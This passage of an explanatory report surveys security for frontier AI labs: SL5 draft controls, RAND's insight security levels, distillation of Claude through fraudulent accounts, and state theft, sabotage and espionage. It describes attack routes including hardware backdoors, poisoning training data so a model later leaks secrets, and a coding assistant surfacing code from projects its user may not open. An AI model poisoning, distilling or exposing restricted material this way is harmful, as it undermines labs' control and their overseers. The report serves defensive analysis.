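An attacker who alters a chip at the factory can install a backdoor that bypasses every other measure in the draft. Thiergart and colleagues mostly recommend established supply-chain guidance. The lab would keep an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how much depends on each, and assess them continuously. It would pass its requirements down to subcontractors, buy critical parts from more than one source where it can, and inspect important hardware with methods such as X-rays. Outside data is also a kind of supply, so the lab would hold it in a staging area for screening.

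The draft also has labs test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for instance to check that they reject unsigned firmware. This should reveal a faulty design or a crate of counterfeits, but it is less useful against a careful attacker. If someone had altered 10 chips in a delivery of 50,000 and the lab tested 500 at random, the sample would have about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.99^10) of including any of the altered chips. The test would then have to detect the alteration, which its designer would have tried to hide.

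### Training across several sites

Labs increasingly want to train one model in several data centres at once, because a single site may lack the power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, give the example of Microsoft, which links distant sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train together almost in real time. They warn that attackers can intercept the traffic on such links.

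The SL5 draft allows encrypted links between sites on the isolated network, with two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one maker's product doesn't expose the traffic. It doesn't allow direct network links between Weight Enclaves, and each enclave must fit inside a single facility. This severely restricts training, because accelerators constantly exchange corrections to the weights, and a full set of corrections can be about as large as the model. In the earlier example, one exchange through the 1-megabit cap would take 185 days, and ordinary training might need another within seconds.

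Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule. They suggest that sites could train separately and exchange corrections once a day on physical drives, but they call this idea speculative. They couldn't settle whether any long-distance link can withstand a leading state, however many encryption devices protect it. If one can, the rule could be relaxed; otherwise, a lab that wants SL5 may have to fit its largest training runs into one building.

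They are also unsure which grade of encryption device is good enough. The draft requires Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies a higher grade, Type 1, but only the government and its contractors can get it.

### How other guidance compares

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation a month before the SL5 draft appeared, explains why labs couldn't simply adopt an existing standard. It found that the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, were not designed for AI training. Conventional guidance concentrates on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators. Monitoring tools may not be able to handle the volume, and the connections have no point at which to inspect the traffic.

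Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a lab saves during training so that it can resume after a failure, are another gap. An attacker could steal a checkpoint, or alter one and wait for the lab to restore it. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends strict controls on checkpoint storage and on the management network that administrators use to restart and update machines, since an intruder on that network could spread across the whole cluster. It also advises starting from SP 800-53 and adding AI-specific requirements, as Thiergart and colleagues did in their draft.

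NIST published its own draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026. In it, Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones by function: computing, data storage, access (where outside requests arrive) and management. The SL5 draft instead defines its Red and Black Zones by where secrets may be. The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves buildings, power and cooling systems, suppliers and personnel to separate work, and so omits much of what makes SL5 difficult.

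| | Thiergart and colleagues | Foundation for American Innovation | Guo and Tomlinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document | Draft requirements | Survey of gaps in existing standards | Threat analysis with basic recommendations |
| Facility in mind | Isolated sites for a lab's own research | Training centre with one owner and one user | Shared centre that trains models and serves customers |
| Buildings and leaked signals | Detailed rules | Notes that most standards say little about leaked signals | Outside its scope |
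| Limit on outgoing data | Mandatory | None among its main recommendations | An option for some high-security centres |

The NIST draft is closer to how labs operate today. The data centre it describes takes requests from the internet, and several organisations may share the machines without fully trusting one another or the operator. It also describes how hardware in a large cluster fails daily, sometimes hourly, and how some defective chips produce wrong arithmetic without reporting an error. These faults make sabotage harder to spot, because a lab used to them might well mistake an attacker's interference for a defective chip.

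Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres lack established security standards, but that may change for more than one level of protection. The agenda that NIST (2026) published for a July workshop listed Thiergart on the SL5 draft and a RAND researcher on a standard for SL3.

### What does not exist yet and what needs a government

Labs can already buy shielded rooms, interlocking doors and network encryptors, but not accelerators that meet the draft's requirements or a reliable detector of poisoned training data. Nobody has a complete SL5 site for training. Nevo states in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the most capable states.

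RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task. It proposes SL5 sites that only run finished models, and judges that they can be built today with proven technology. The design strictly separates the parts of the system, connects them with devices that let data travel in only one direction, and uses mathematical methods to verify that components behave as intended. The two positions are compatible, since running a model is simpler than training one, and Nevo also proposes starting with small sites that don't do the main training. But securing a finished model is of limited use if somebody already copied its weights during training elsewhere.

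Several other measures are unavailable to a private company acting alone. Besides the NSA's encryption devices, the US government has a programme of trusted chip factories that is open only to companies with government contracts. It has also kept some anti-tamper technology to itself. Government officials normally accredit ICD 705 facilities. The SL5 draft instead lets a lab's own security chief certify the building, but Thiergart and colleagues question whether such a certificate would mean much. Even monitoring employees may require new legal authority in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

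Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wants the US government to provide the missing protections through a two- to three-year programme. Defence researchers would develop ways to rewrite insecure code automatically, a large task because some companies have billions of lines of it. Agencies would share anti-tamper technology and create a screening process for AI staff, following a precedent in the nuclear industry. The government would build small pilot sites first, then full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. It would own the full-scale sites and run them in partnership with companies, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

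The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would also test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. This may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because commercial testers can't convincingly imitate a leading state.

Nevo argues for public money because a lab suffers only part of the damage when someone compromises its models. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, the lab's profits are unaffected until the war starts. Nevo also argues that a lab that pays for much better security on its own falls behind rivals that don't. Both arguments are persuasive, though a site owned by the US government would offer little protection against that government.

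It is currently unclear whom a lab should call during an attack. The US has not formally designated data centres as critical infrastructure, and according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), no federal agency is therefore responsible for leading the national response when someone targets them.

### When the cryptography weakens

Even a lab that builds all of this correctly could suddenly lose some of its protection if someone finds a flaw in the cryptography it relies on. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that each company's tests of unreleased models had turned up flaws in certain encryption methods on which internet security depends. The flaws are mathematical, so they had always been there. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public,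 and the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer, use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

Both companies had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. The NSA had already told the operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they are able to. It also quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common families of encryption. Prince had been briefed but couldn't give details.

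A lab that met all 43 SL5 controls in November would still have met them in December, but it might have been less protected. For example, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different manufacturers, to guard against flaws in one maker's hardware or software. If both devices rely on the same weak mathematics, the second adds very little protection. FIPS 140-3 doesn't solve this, because it grades how well a device is built, and a well-built device can run an algorithm that later fails.

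A lab can't protect traffic after an attacker has recorded it. If a foreign intelligence service copies the encrypted data passing between two of a lab's sites in 2026 and learns to decrypt it in 2029, the model weights in it will probably be out of date, but some of the research might still be current. The draft's more old-fashioned measures, such as an air gap, a bandwidth limit and a guarded door, protect better against this because they don't depend on any algorithm. The risk also makes the draft's expensive conduits for already encrypted traffic seem less excessive.

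Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness means being able to change algorithms rather than trusting any one of them. Changing them in network equipment mostly takes money and effort. Accelerators are harder because the draft has them check firmware against keys that the manufacturer embeds in the hardware. If the signature method behind those keys failed, an attacker might be able to forge approved firmware, and a lab might have to replace the chips. Anyone ordering accelerators now for 2029 would do well to ask how the chips would switch to a new signature method.

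## Protecting research ideas as well as model files

The SL5 draft's cap on outgoing data protects a model's weights because they are so large, but it can't stop someone from explaining a research idea in conversation. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, addresses this problem. It sorts insights into three groups. The first concerns training, such as a new model architecture or a better way to clean data. The second improves a model after its main training, and the third makes a finished model cheaper or more effective to run.

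### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

A lab can keep its weights on a few servers and ban copies on laptops, as RAND's 2024 benchmarks require from the second level up. It can't easily do the same with ideas, because researchers need them for their work. A single training method might exist as code on several laptops, a design document, a slide for executives, a chat thread and the memories of eight people, and encryption helps protect all of these except the memories.

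Some ideas are also more exposed than others because outsiders can infer them from a released model. When a lab releases a model that reasons at length before answering, rivals can see the general concept and start copying it, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Experts they consulted thought an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Something more complicated, such as a custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, is much harder to steal.

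### What the ideas are worth

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the computing power it saves. Better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, or greater capability with the same amount, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains.

The eight-month halving time in RAND's report, a gain of almost threefold per year, is based on data from 2012 to 2023, before labs began selling models trained to reason at length.

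Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a faster rate of about sixfold per year, which would halve the compute in less than five months. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. By comparing models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, they estimated k at 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 per year. For C to stay the same, the natural logarithm of F must therefore fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. That means dividing the compute by e^1.77, which is about 6.

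k is the weak point because it comes from only three families of Llama models. Two of them imply a gain of four- or fivefold per year, and the third implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no gain) to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a higher rate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, based on how little compute later models needed to match existing ones. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look very efficient by comparison. Sixfold seems the most reasonable of the recent figures, but it is very uncertain.

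The gains also arrive more unevenly than annual averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older design to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The gains were also much smaller for small training runs, perhaps 20-fold over a decade, compared with thousands-fold for large ones. A thief with few chips may therefore gain much less from the same secret than a thief with many.

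Methods applied after the main training can be just as valuable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier. A rival with its own version of GPT-4o could have saved some of that time by stealing the method, though it would still have had to pay for the training.

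Progress may have sped up since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, analysed figures that OpenAI had published on how well its models predict unseen text. It found that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Better algorithms and more compute both reduce this error, so the figure doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone. If better algorithms caused much of the acceleration, a year of stolen insights is worth more now than the eight-month figure suggests, though it may also go out of date sooner.

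### Forty-four attack vectors

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in May 2025. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten contributed in writing. The researchers also held eight interviews. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for each grade of attacker and how well defences would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of judgments to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

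The report describes the scoring in two slightly different ways. In the more detailed description, the experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale. If that description is accurate, a high score means that most experts thought an attack was possible, not that they thought it would probably succeed.

The group included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence (spying through people), but only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. It was well qualified to judge how attackers work, but less qualified to judge how the defences would affect research.

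The resulting list has 44 attack vectors, 38 of which come from RAND's work on weights. The six new ones are:

- drawing information out of an employee in an apparently innocent conversation
- former employees
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

Most of these would be very slow ways to steal a file of several terabytes, but they work well for stealing a paragraph of text. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers obtained sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts just by looking around.

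AI tools can also expose secret research. A coding assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase might suggest code from a project that the engineer using it isn't allowed to open. Nobody has to break in, and the engineer may not realise that the code is secret.

The experts rated human intelligence and other threats outside computing as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. That rating can't apply equally to every human route. An amateur with $1,000 is very unlikely to train a spy and get them hired, and RAND's experts in 2024 gave that vector the lowest score for every attacker below the level of a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues specifically name simpler vectors as open to amateurs, including tricking staff, approaching former employees, and finding exposed passwords or badly configured systems. These all depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. The full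 scores are missing from the appendix where the report says they appear, so readers can't check how the experts rated extortion, for example.

Much of the experts' concern was about loyal employees who say too much at a conference or a party. These employees may not know which details are secret, and AI research has a culture of open discussion.

### How a researcher's day changes

The report's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the attacker grades as the levels for weights do. They assume that the lab already protects its weights suitably. A lab can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. The main method for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that each person and system holds only the part it needs.

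A researcher would notice little at **ISL1**. She signs a confidentiality agreement that covers insights, and security software monitors her laptop for signs of an attack, but she can still read any team's documents.

At **ISL2**, managers share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. Researchers can't discuss it by text message or personal email, and they can install only approved browser extensions. They receive security training and go through a formal exit process when they leave the company.

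At **ISL3**, the rules start to interfere with the researcher's work. She can't use her own laptop or a USB drive, and she locks her notebooks away when she leaves her desk. Her computer may block screenshots. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement. The lab screens new staff, makes spot checks and uses software to look for unusual behaviour.

At ISL4, a researcher leaves her phone outside and works on a network with no internet connection. Opening the most sensitive material takes two people, and guards may search her bag on the way out. She needs approval for foreign travel and must report relationships that someone could use to pressure her. The lab reviews her papers and social media posts if they touch on sensitive work. It also makes people in powerful roles take holidays, so that a stand-in might notice anything odd. The lab bans outside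 AI coding assistants, though a frontier lab could presumably run its own model inside the secure network.

At **ISL5**, a researcher can do and discuss her work only on secure premises, and she may have to live on or beside the site. She can belong to only one of the most sensitive compartments. Only people cleared under a single country's system can see the most sensitive insights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many labs may already meet ISL1 and ISL2, and they compare ISL3 to existing practice in defence contracting. They expect labs to need government help for some of the measures at the top two levels.

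### One training recipe at three levels

The report follows a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data. Another team has invented a recipe that greatly reduces the cost of training, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. In a lab with no compartments, a colleague pastes the one-paragraph recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

At ISL2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader. The leader sends a summary of how the data affects the results but leaves out the recipe. A thief who breaks into Chen's account gets only the summary. This protection depends on the leader's discipline, since pasting the recipe would be quicker.

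At ISL3, the recipe is in a compartment called ALPINE, and Chen is in another called SUMMIT. ALPINE's owner authorises a transfer, and one of its researchers writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed between these compartments before. A spy who requested material from many compartments would leave a conspicuous trail, but these controls would not detect a member of ALPINE who memorised the paragraph.

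At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request to administrators who have no access to the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive. A foreign service that recruits Chen still has to recruit someone else to get the recipe.

An attacker who took over all of SUMMIT's computers at this level would find the summary, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues slightly overstate the protection when they say the attacker would learn nothing about ALPINE. If the summary revealed that the recipe works far better when the data comes in a certain order, a good researcher might guess much of the method. Shorter ideas are harder to summarize in a way that is both useful and safe.

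### What compartmentalisation costs

The experts disagreed about whether the stricter measures are worthwhile, though both sides generally accepted that strong security is expensive and that the threat calls for it. The report doesn't measure how much the measures would slow research.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the rules slow a lab's algorithmic progress by a fifth, so that after five years it has made four years' worth of progress. If algorithms improve threefold per year, the lab then needs three times as much compute for the same result as it would have needed without the rules. A rival that stole a year of the lab's insights could gain about the same factor. The rules are therefore worthwhile if a state would otherwise steal nearly everything, but not if leaks are rare and soon out of date. A lab can reduce the slowdown by reserving the strictest rules for ideas that rivals are unlikely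 to discover soon.

Some of the harm would be hard to see. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. ISL5 makes this very difficult, because Chen can't ask about a recipe she doesn't know exists. Under ISL4, labs also circulate slightly altered versions of sensitive documents, including training recipes, to trace leaks. A researcher with an altered recipe might waste time on an experiment that can't work.

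Secrecy also deprives other researchers of useful methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the historical gains to the transformer, which was published in 2017. Keeping it secret might have given its inventors a huge lead, but everyone else would have progressed more slowly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who stole reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences to train a model, before its publication could have used it to improve every later model they trained. But they also credit the method with making models better aligned, so keeping it secret would have denied other developers a safety technique. They take no position on which insights labs should share.

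The effect on outside safety review depends on what the reviewers need. They can often test a finished model without the training recipe, but they need internal data to know how fast a lab is progressing. Labs rarely share that data, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist made an exception in November 2026 with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which published the company's measurements of how well its models predict text. He acknowledged that this would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for accepting "a real cost to itself".

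METR published its finding of a sevenfold acceleration two days later, and Kaplan released Anthropic's own figures the following week. Labs can evidently publish useful measurements of progress without revealing the methods behind it. ISL4's review of publications wouldn't necessarily block such measurements, though a cautious reviewer might.

ISL5 is harder to reconcile with outside review. It rules out routine sharing of the most sensitive insights with foreign governments, so the UK's AI Security Institute probably couldn't examine an American lab's most important training methods. Safety staff inside the lab would also struggle, because few people could notice that two projects are dangerous in combination if nobody may belong to two of the top compartments. The lab could let a small safety team see everything, but its members would become obvious recruitment targets for foreign intelligence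 services.

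## Why states target AI labs

States have at least four aims when they target AI companies. A foreign intelligence service that recruits someone inside a lab, for example, may want something other than the model. Each aim calls for different defences, and a defence against one can make another easier to achieve. Keeping copies of the weights in three other cities helps a lab recover from a missile strike, but it also gives thieves three more places to steal them from.

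| Aim | What the state hopes to gain | Defences that help most |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire a capability | The model, or the know-how to build one | Limits on copying, compartments, screening of customers |
| Deny it to a rival | Time, while the rival rebuilds | Distant backups, spare computing power, checks for tampering |
| Learn a rival's progress | A better guess about when to race, bargain or attack | Compartments, care over senior staff's outside contacts |
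| Pressure or frighten staff | Resignations, cooperation, or a company that drops a customer | Protection at home, quick reporting of threats, help from police |

### Acquiring a capability

A state that copies a rival's methods avoids paying for the failed experiments that led to them. If export controls limit the chips it can buy, methods that need fewer chips are especially valuable.

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account from May 2022 to April 2023, according to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become technology chief of one Chinese start-up and then founded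 another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. In August the trial judge threw out all seven espionage counts for insufficient evidence of this (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026) and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The theft convictions stand, though by October he was appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

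The most suggestive link to the state is Ding's application in late 2023 to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government. He wrote that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. The application shows that he wanted the government's support, but it doesn't show that he was working for it. In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on his company and on an investment firm and three related entities, but sanctions don't require proof before a jury.

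A state can benefit from theft without ordering it. If it rewards people who bring home useful technology, some will take the risk on their own initiative. These thieves are usually far less capable than a professional intelligence operation, but an agreement between two governments won't by itself stop them.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation is a hard case because nobody has to break in. The copier can collect a model's answers through ordinary customer accounts.

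In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude, in the post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic said the companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Abilities it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
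| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A lab looking at one account at a time might see nothing odd, so it has to look for accounts that behave alike.

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US congressional committee. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini model.

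The three companies Anthropic named did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in 2025, when it published a paper in *Nature* about its R1 model, by denying that it had trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged, however, that web pages in its training data contained text those models had generated. Critics of Anthropic pointed out that it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

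Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, because only Anthropic has the full records of who used its service. DeepSeek has reported that about 800,000 training examples, most of them generated with R1, made much smaller models considerably better at reasoning. If Anthropic's figures are right, that comparison suggests 150,000 exchanges would be a useful supplement and 13 million could matter a great deal, though the copier would still have to pay for the training.

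Anthropic accused companies, not the Chinese government, of distilling its models, and wanting a better product is reason enough for a company to do so. It is also debatable whether distillation is theft, because it breaks the lab's terms of service but gives the copier only answers that the lab chose to sell. Labs can screen new customers, limit suspicious accounts and hide a model's detailed reasoning. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but a lab that sells its model's answers to the public can't prevent it entirely.

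### Denying a capability to a rival

A state that can't catch up with a rival in AI may still be able to slow the rival down by destroying its technology. This doesn't require understanding the technology, so it suits states that have good missiles but a weak AI industry.

On 1 March 2026, during the war that followed US and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a drone that landed nearby damaged one in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

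Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 American companies on 31 March. Two days later they claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon data centre in Bahrain (IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). In July they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the July claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026).

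Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon in the March attack, so its responsibility is clearer than any government's in the other cases here. Its purpose is uncertain. The sites ran ordinary cloud services, and the outages disrupted banks, payments and food delivery. The US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its use of the model (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*). There is no public evidence that Iran was trying to stop anyone from training a model.

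Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that a failure in one leaves the others running, but Iranian strikes damaged several zones in Bahrain. In September the company concluded that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. A lab could also protect its weights with backups, but if it lost a large training site, it might wait many months for replacement chips.

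Sabotage can also be covert. Stuxnet, malicious software that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant before researchers identified it in 2010. No equivalent attack on an AI lab is publicly known.

### Would rivals sabotage a state that got too far ahead?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would attack a rival's AI projects to stop it from becoming dominant. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their argument has roughly five premises:

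1. A state that alone controlled AI far beyond human ability could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rival states would regard either outcome as a threat to their survival.
3. They could tell that a project was getting close while there was still time to act.
4. They could stop it, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres.
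5. They would consider sabotage less dangerous than waiting.

If all five hold, a state that bids for dominance should expect rivals to sabotage it. A government that understands this has a reason to hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes the great powers' situation. They propose that states make it more stable by agreeing which responses are proportionate, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals verify each other's activities.

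The claim about timing is probably the weakest. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may misjudge how far a rival has got. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show which algorithms it is running. Even if algorithms improve only threefold a year, a lab can repeat last year's largest training run with a third of the computing power, perhaps in a building that nobody is watching. A state could also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. Spies inside labs would reduce both kinds of error, so states have another reason to recruit them.

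Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which depended on clear red lines and near-certain retaliation. AI progress is gradual, so there may be no obvious moment to attack. A lab that loses a data centre can restore its weights and continue elsewhere, so the attacker may gain only a few months and enrage its opponent. The attack might still be worthwhile if the attacker is only a few months behind.

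The hardest premise to judge is how much a state would risk by attacking. Iran's strikes show that a state will hit American-owned data centres once a war has begun. They are much weaker evidence about whether China would bomb a data centre in Texas in peacetime, or whether the United States would bomb one in Inner Mongolia, since both countries have nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is much more plausible because the attacker can deny it and the victim may not be sure it happened.

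A lead in AI also might not bring lasting dominance, because a state would have to turn better models into military or economic power before others caught up. That could require factories, weapons and soldiers as well as software. But governments act on what they fear, so rivals who believe a lead would bring dominance have a motive to target AI labs even if they are wrong.

A foreign state would find it very hard to observe or sabotage a lab with SL5 protection. If MAIM keeps the peace by deterrence, such a lab weakens that deterrence, and rivals might attack while the secure site was still being built. But a lab left open to foreign sabotage may also be open to theft, possibly by someone much more reckless than a government. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, so they would need protection that stops some intruders while leaving the great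 powers confident that they could intervene.

### Learning how far a rival has got

A government may want to know about a rival's progress without wanting the rival's technology. It might negotiate if it thinks the rival is two years ahead, but spend heavily to catch up if it thinks the gap is only two months. Even an executive who never sees code can be a good source on schedules, chip orders and conversations with politicians.

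The most prominent recent allegation concerns Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that labs use. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies considered an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset (excerpted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot*, 2026). Surveillance of her had revealed a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had faced claims that it diverted Nvidia chips to China, and had said there was no evidence of such exports.

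Nvidia first described the contacts as normal customer meetings. Huang then acknowledged to the board that he had been intimate with the woman, according to another Times report cited in AsiaOne's *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). President Trump announced an FBI investigation on 8 November, and Huang resigned four days later. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Nvidia had "no reason to believe" that its secrets or national security had suffered. The Associated Press could not confirm the reports of the affair. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation a groundless smear (Xinhua, *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO*, 2026).

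The claim that China's government was involved rests on classified intelligence that anonymous people described to reporters and that the public cannot check. Huang's resignation is not evidence for it. It is also unclear what the woman is supposed to have passed on. The officials' worries included information about Nvidia and Huang's insight into Trump's thinking on chip exports. Huang had lobbied for looser limits on sales to China, so a person close to him might also have hoped to influence American policy.

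German prosecutors allege that a married couple posed as interpreters and car-industry employees to cultivate professors in AI and other fields. Some of the professors travelled to China to give paid lectures that they thought were for civilians, but the audience came from state arms companies (Martin and Heijmans, 2026, *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying*). If the allegation is true, the professors disclosed the information themselves, so a system that watches for unusual downloads would not have detected it.

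Labs can also give states less reason for this kind of spying by publishing measures of their progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in late 2026. A foreign government might not trust the figures, but it could compare them with what its spies reported.

### Pressuring and frightening staff

Frightened employees may resign, hand over information or urge their company to drop a controversial customer. In November 2026 US prosecutors charged a Russian national, Igor D'iu, with acting as an agent of Russia and stalking employees of an American technology and defence company. Prosecutors didn't name the company in the indictment, but reporters understand it to be Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia.

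D'iu's handlers allegedly sent him profiles of employees, with their home addresses, relatives and supposed weaknesses. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports allegations that he followed one woman for nearly 30 miles from the company's office until she went to a police car for help. He has been in federal custody since his first court appearance on 2 November (Maxwell, 2026, *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers*). Prosecutors have not yet proved these allegations at trial.

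An FBI official stated that the Russian government recruited, directed and funded D'iu. The published evidence includes three cash payments of $15,000, forged identity documents sent from abroad and D'iu's own statements to investigators. He told them that his handlers had said he was working for "the Motherland", and that the company was a target because it was helping Ukraine. This is good evidence that somebody was directing him, but weaker evidence of who it was, since a man recruited over the messaging app Telegram may know only what his handlers tell him.

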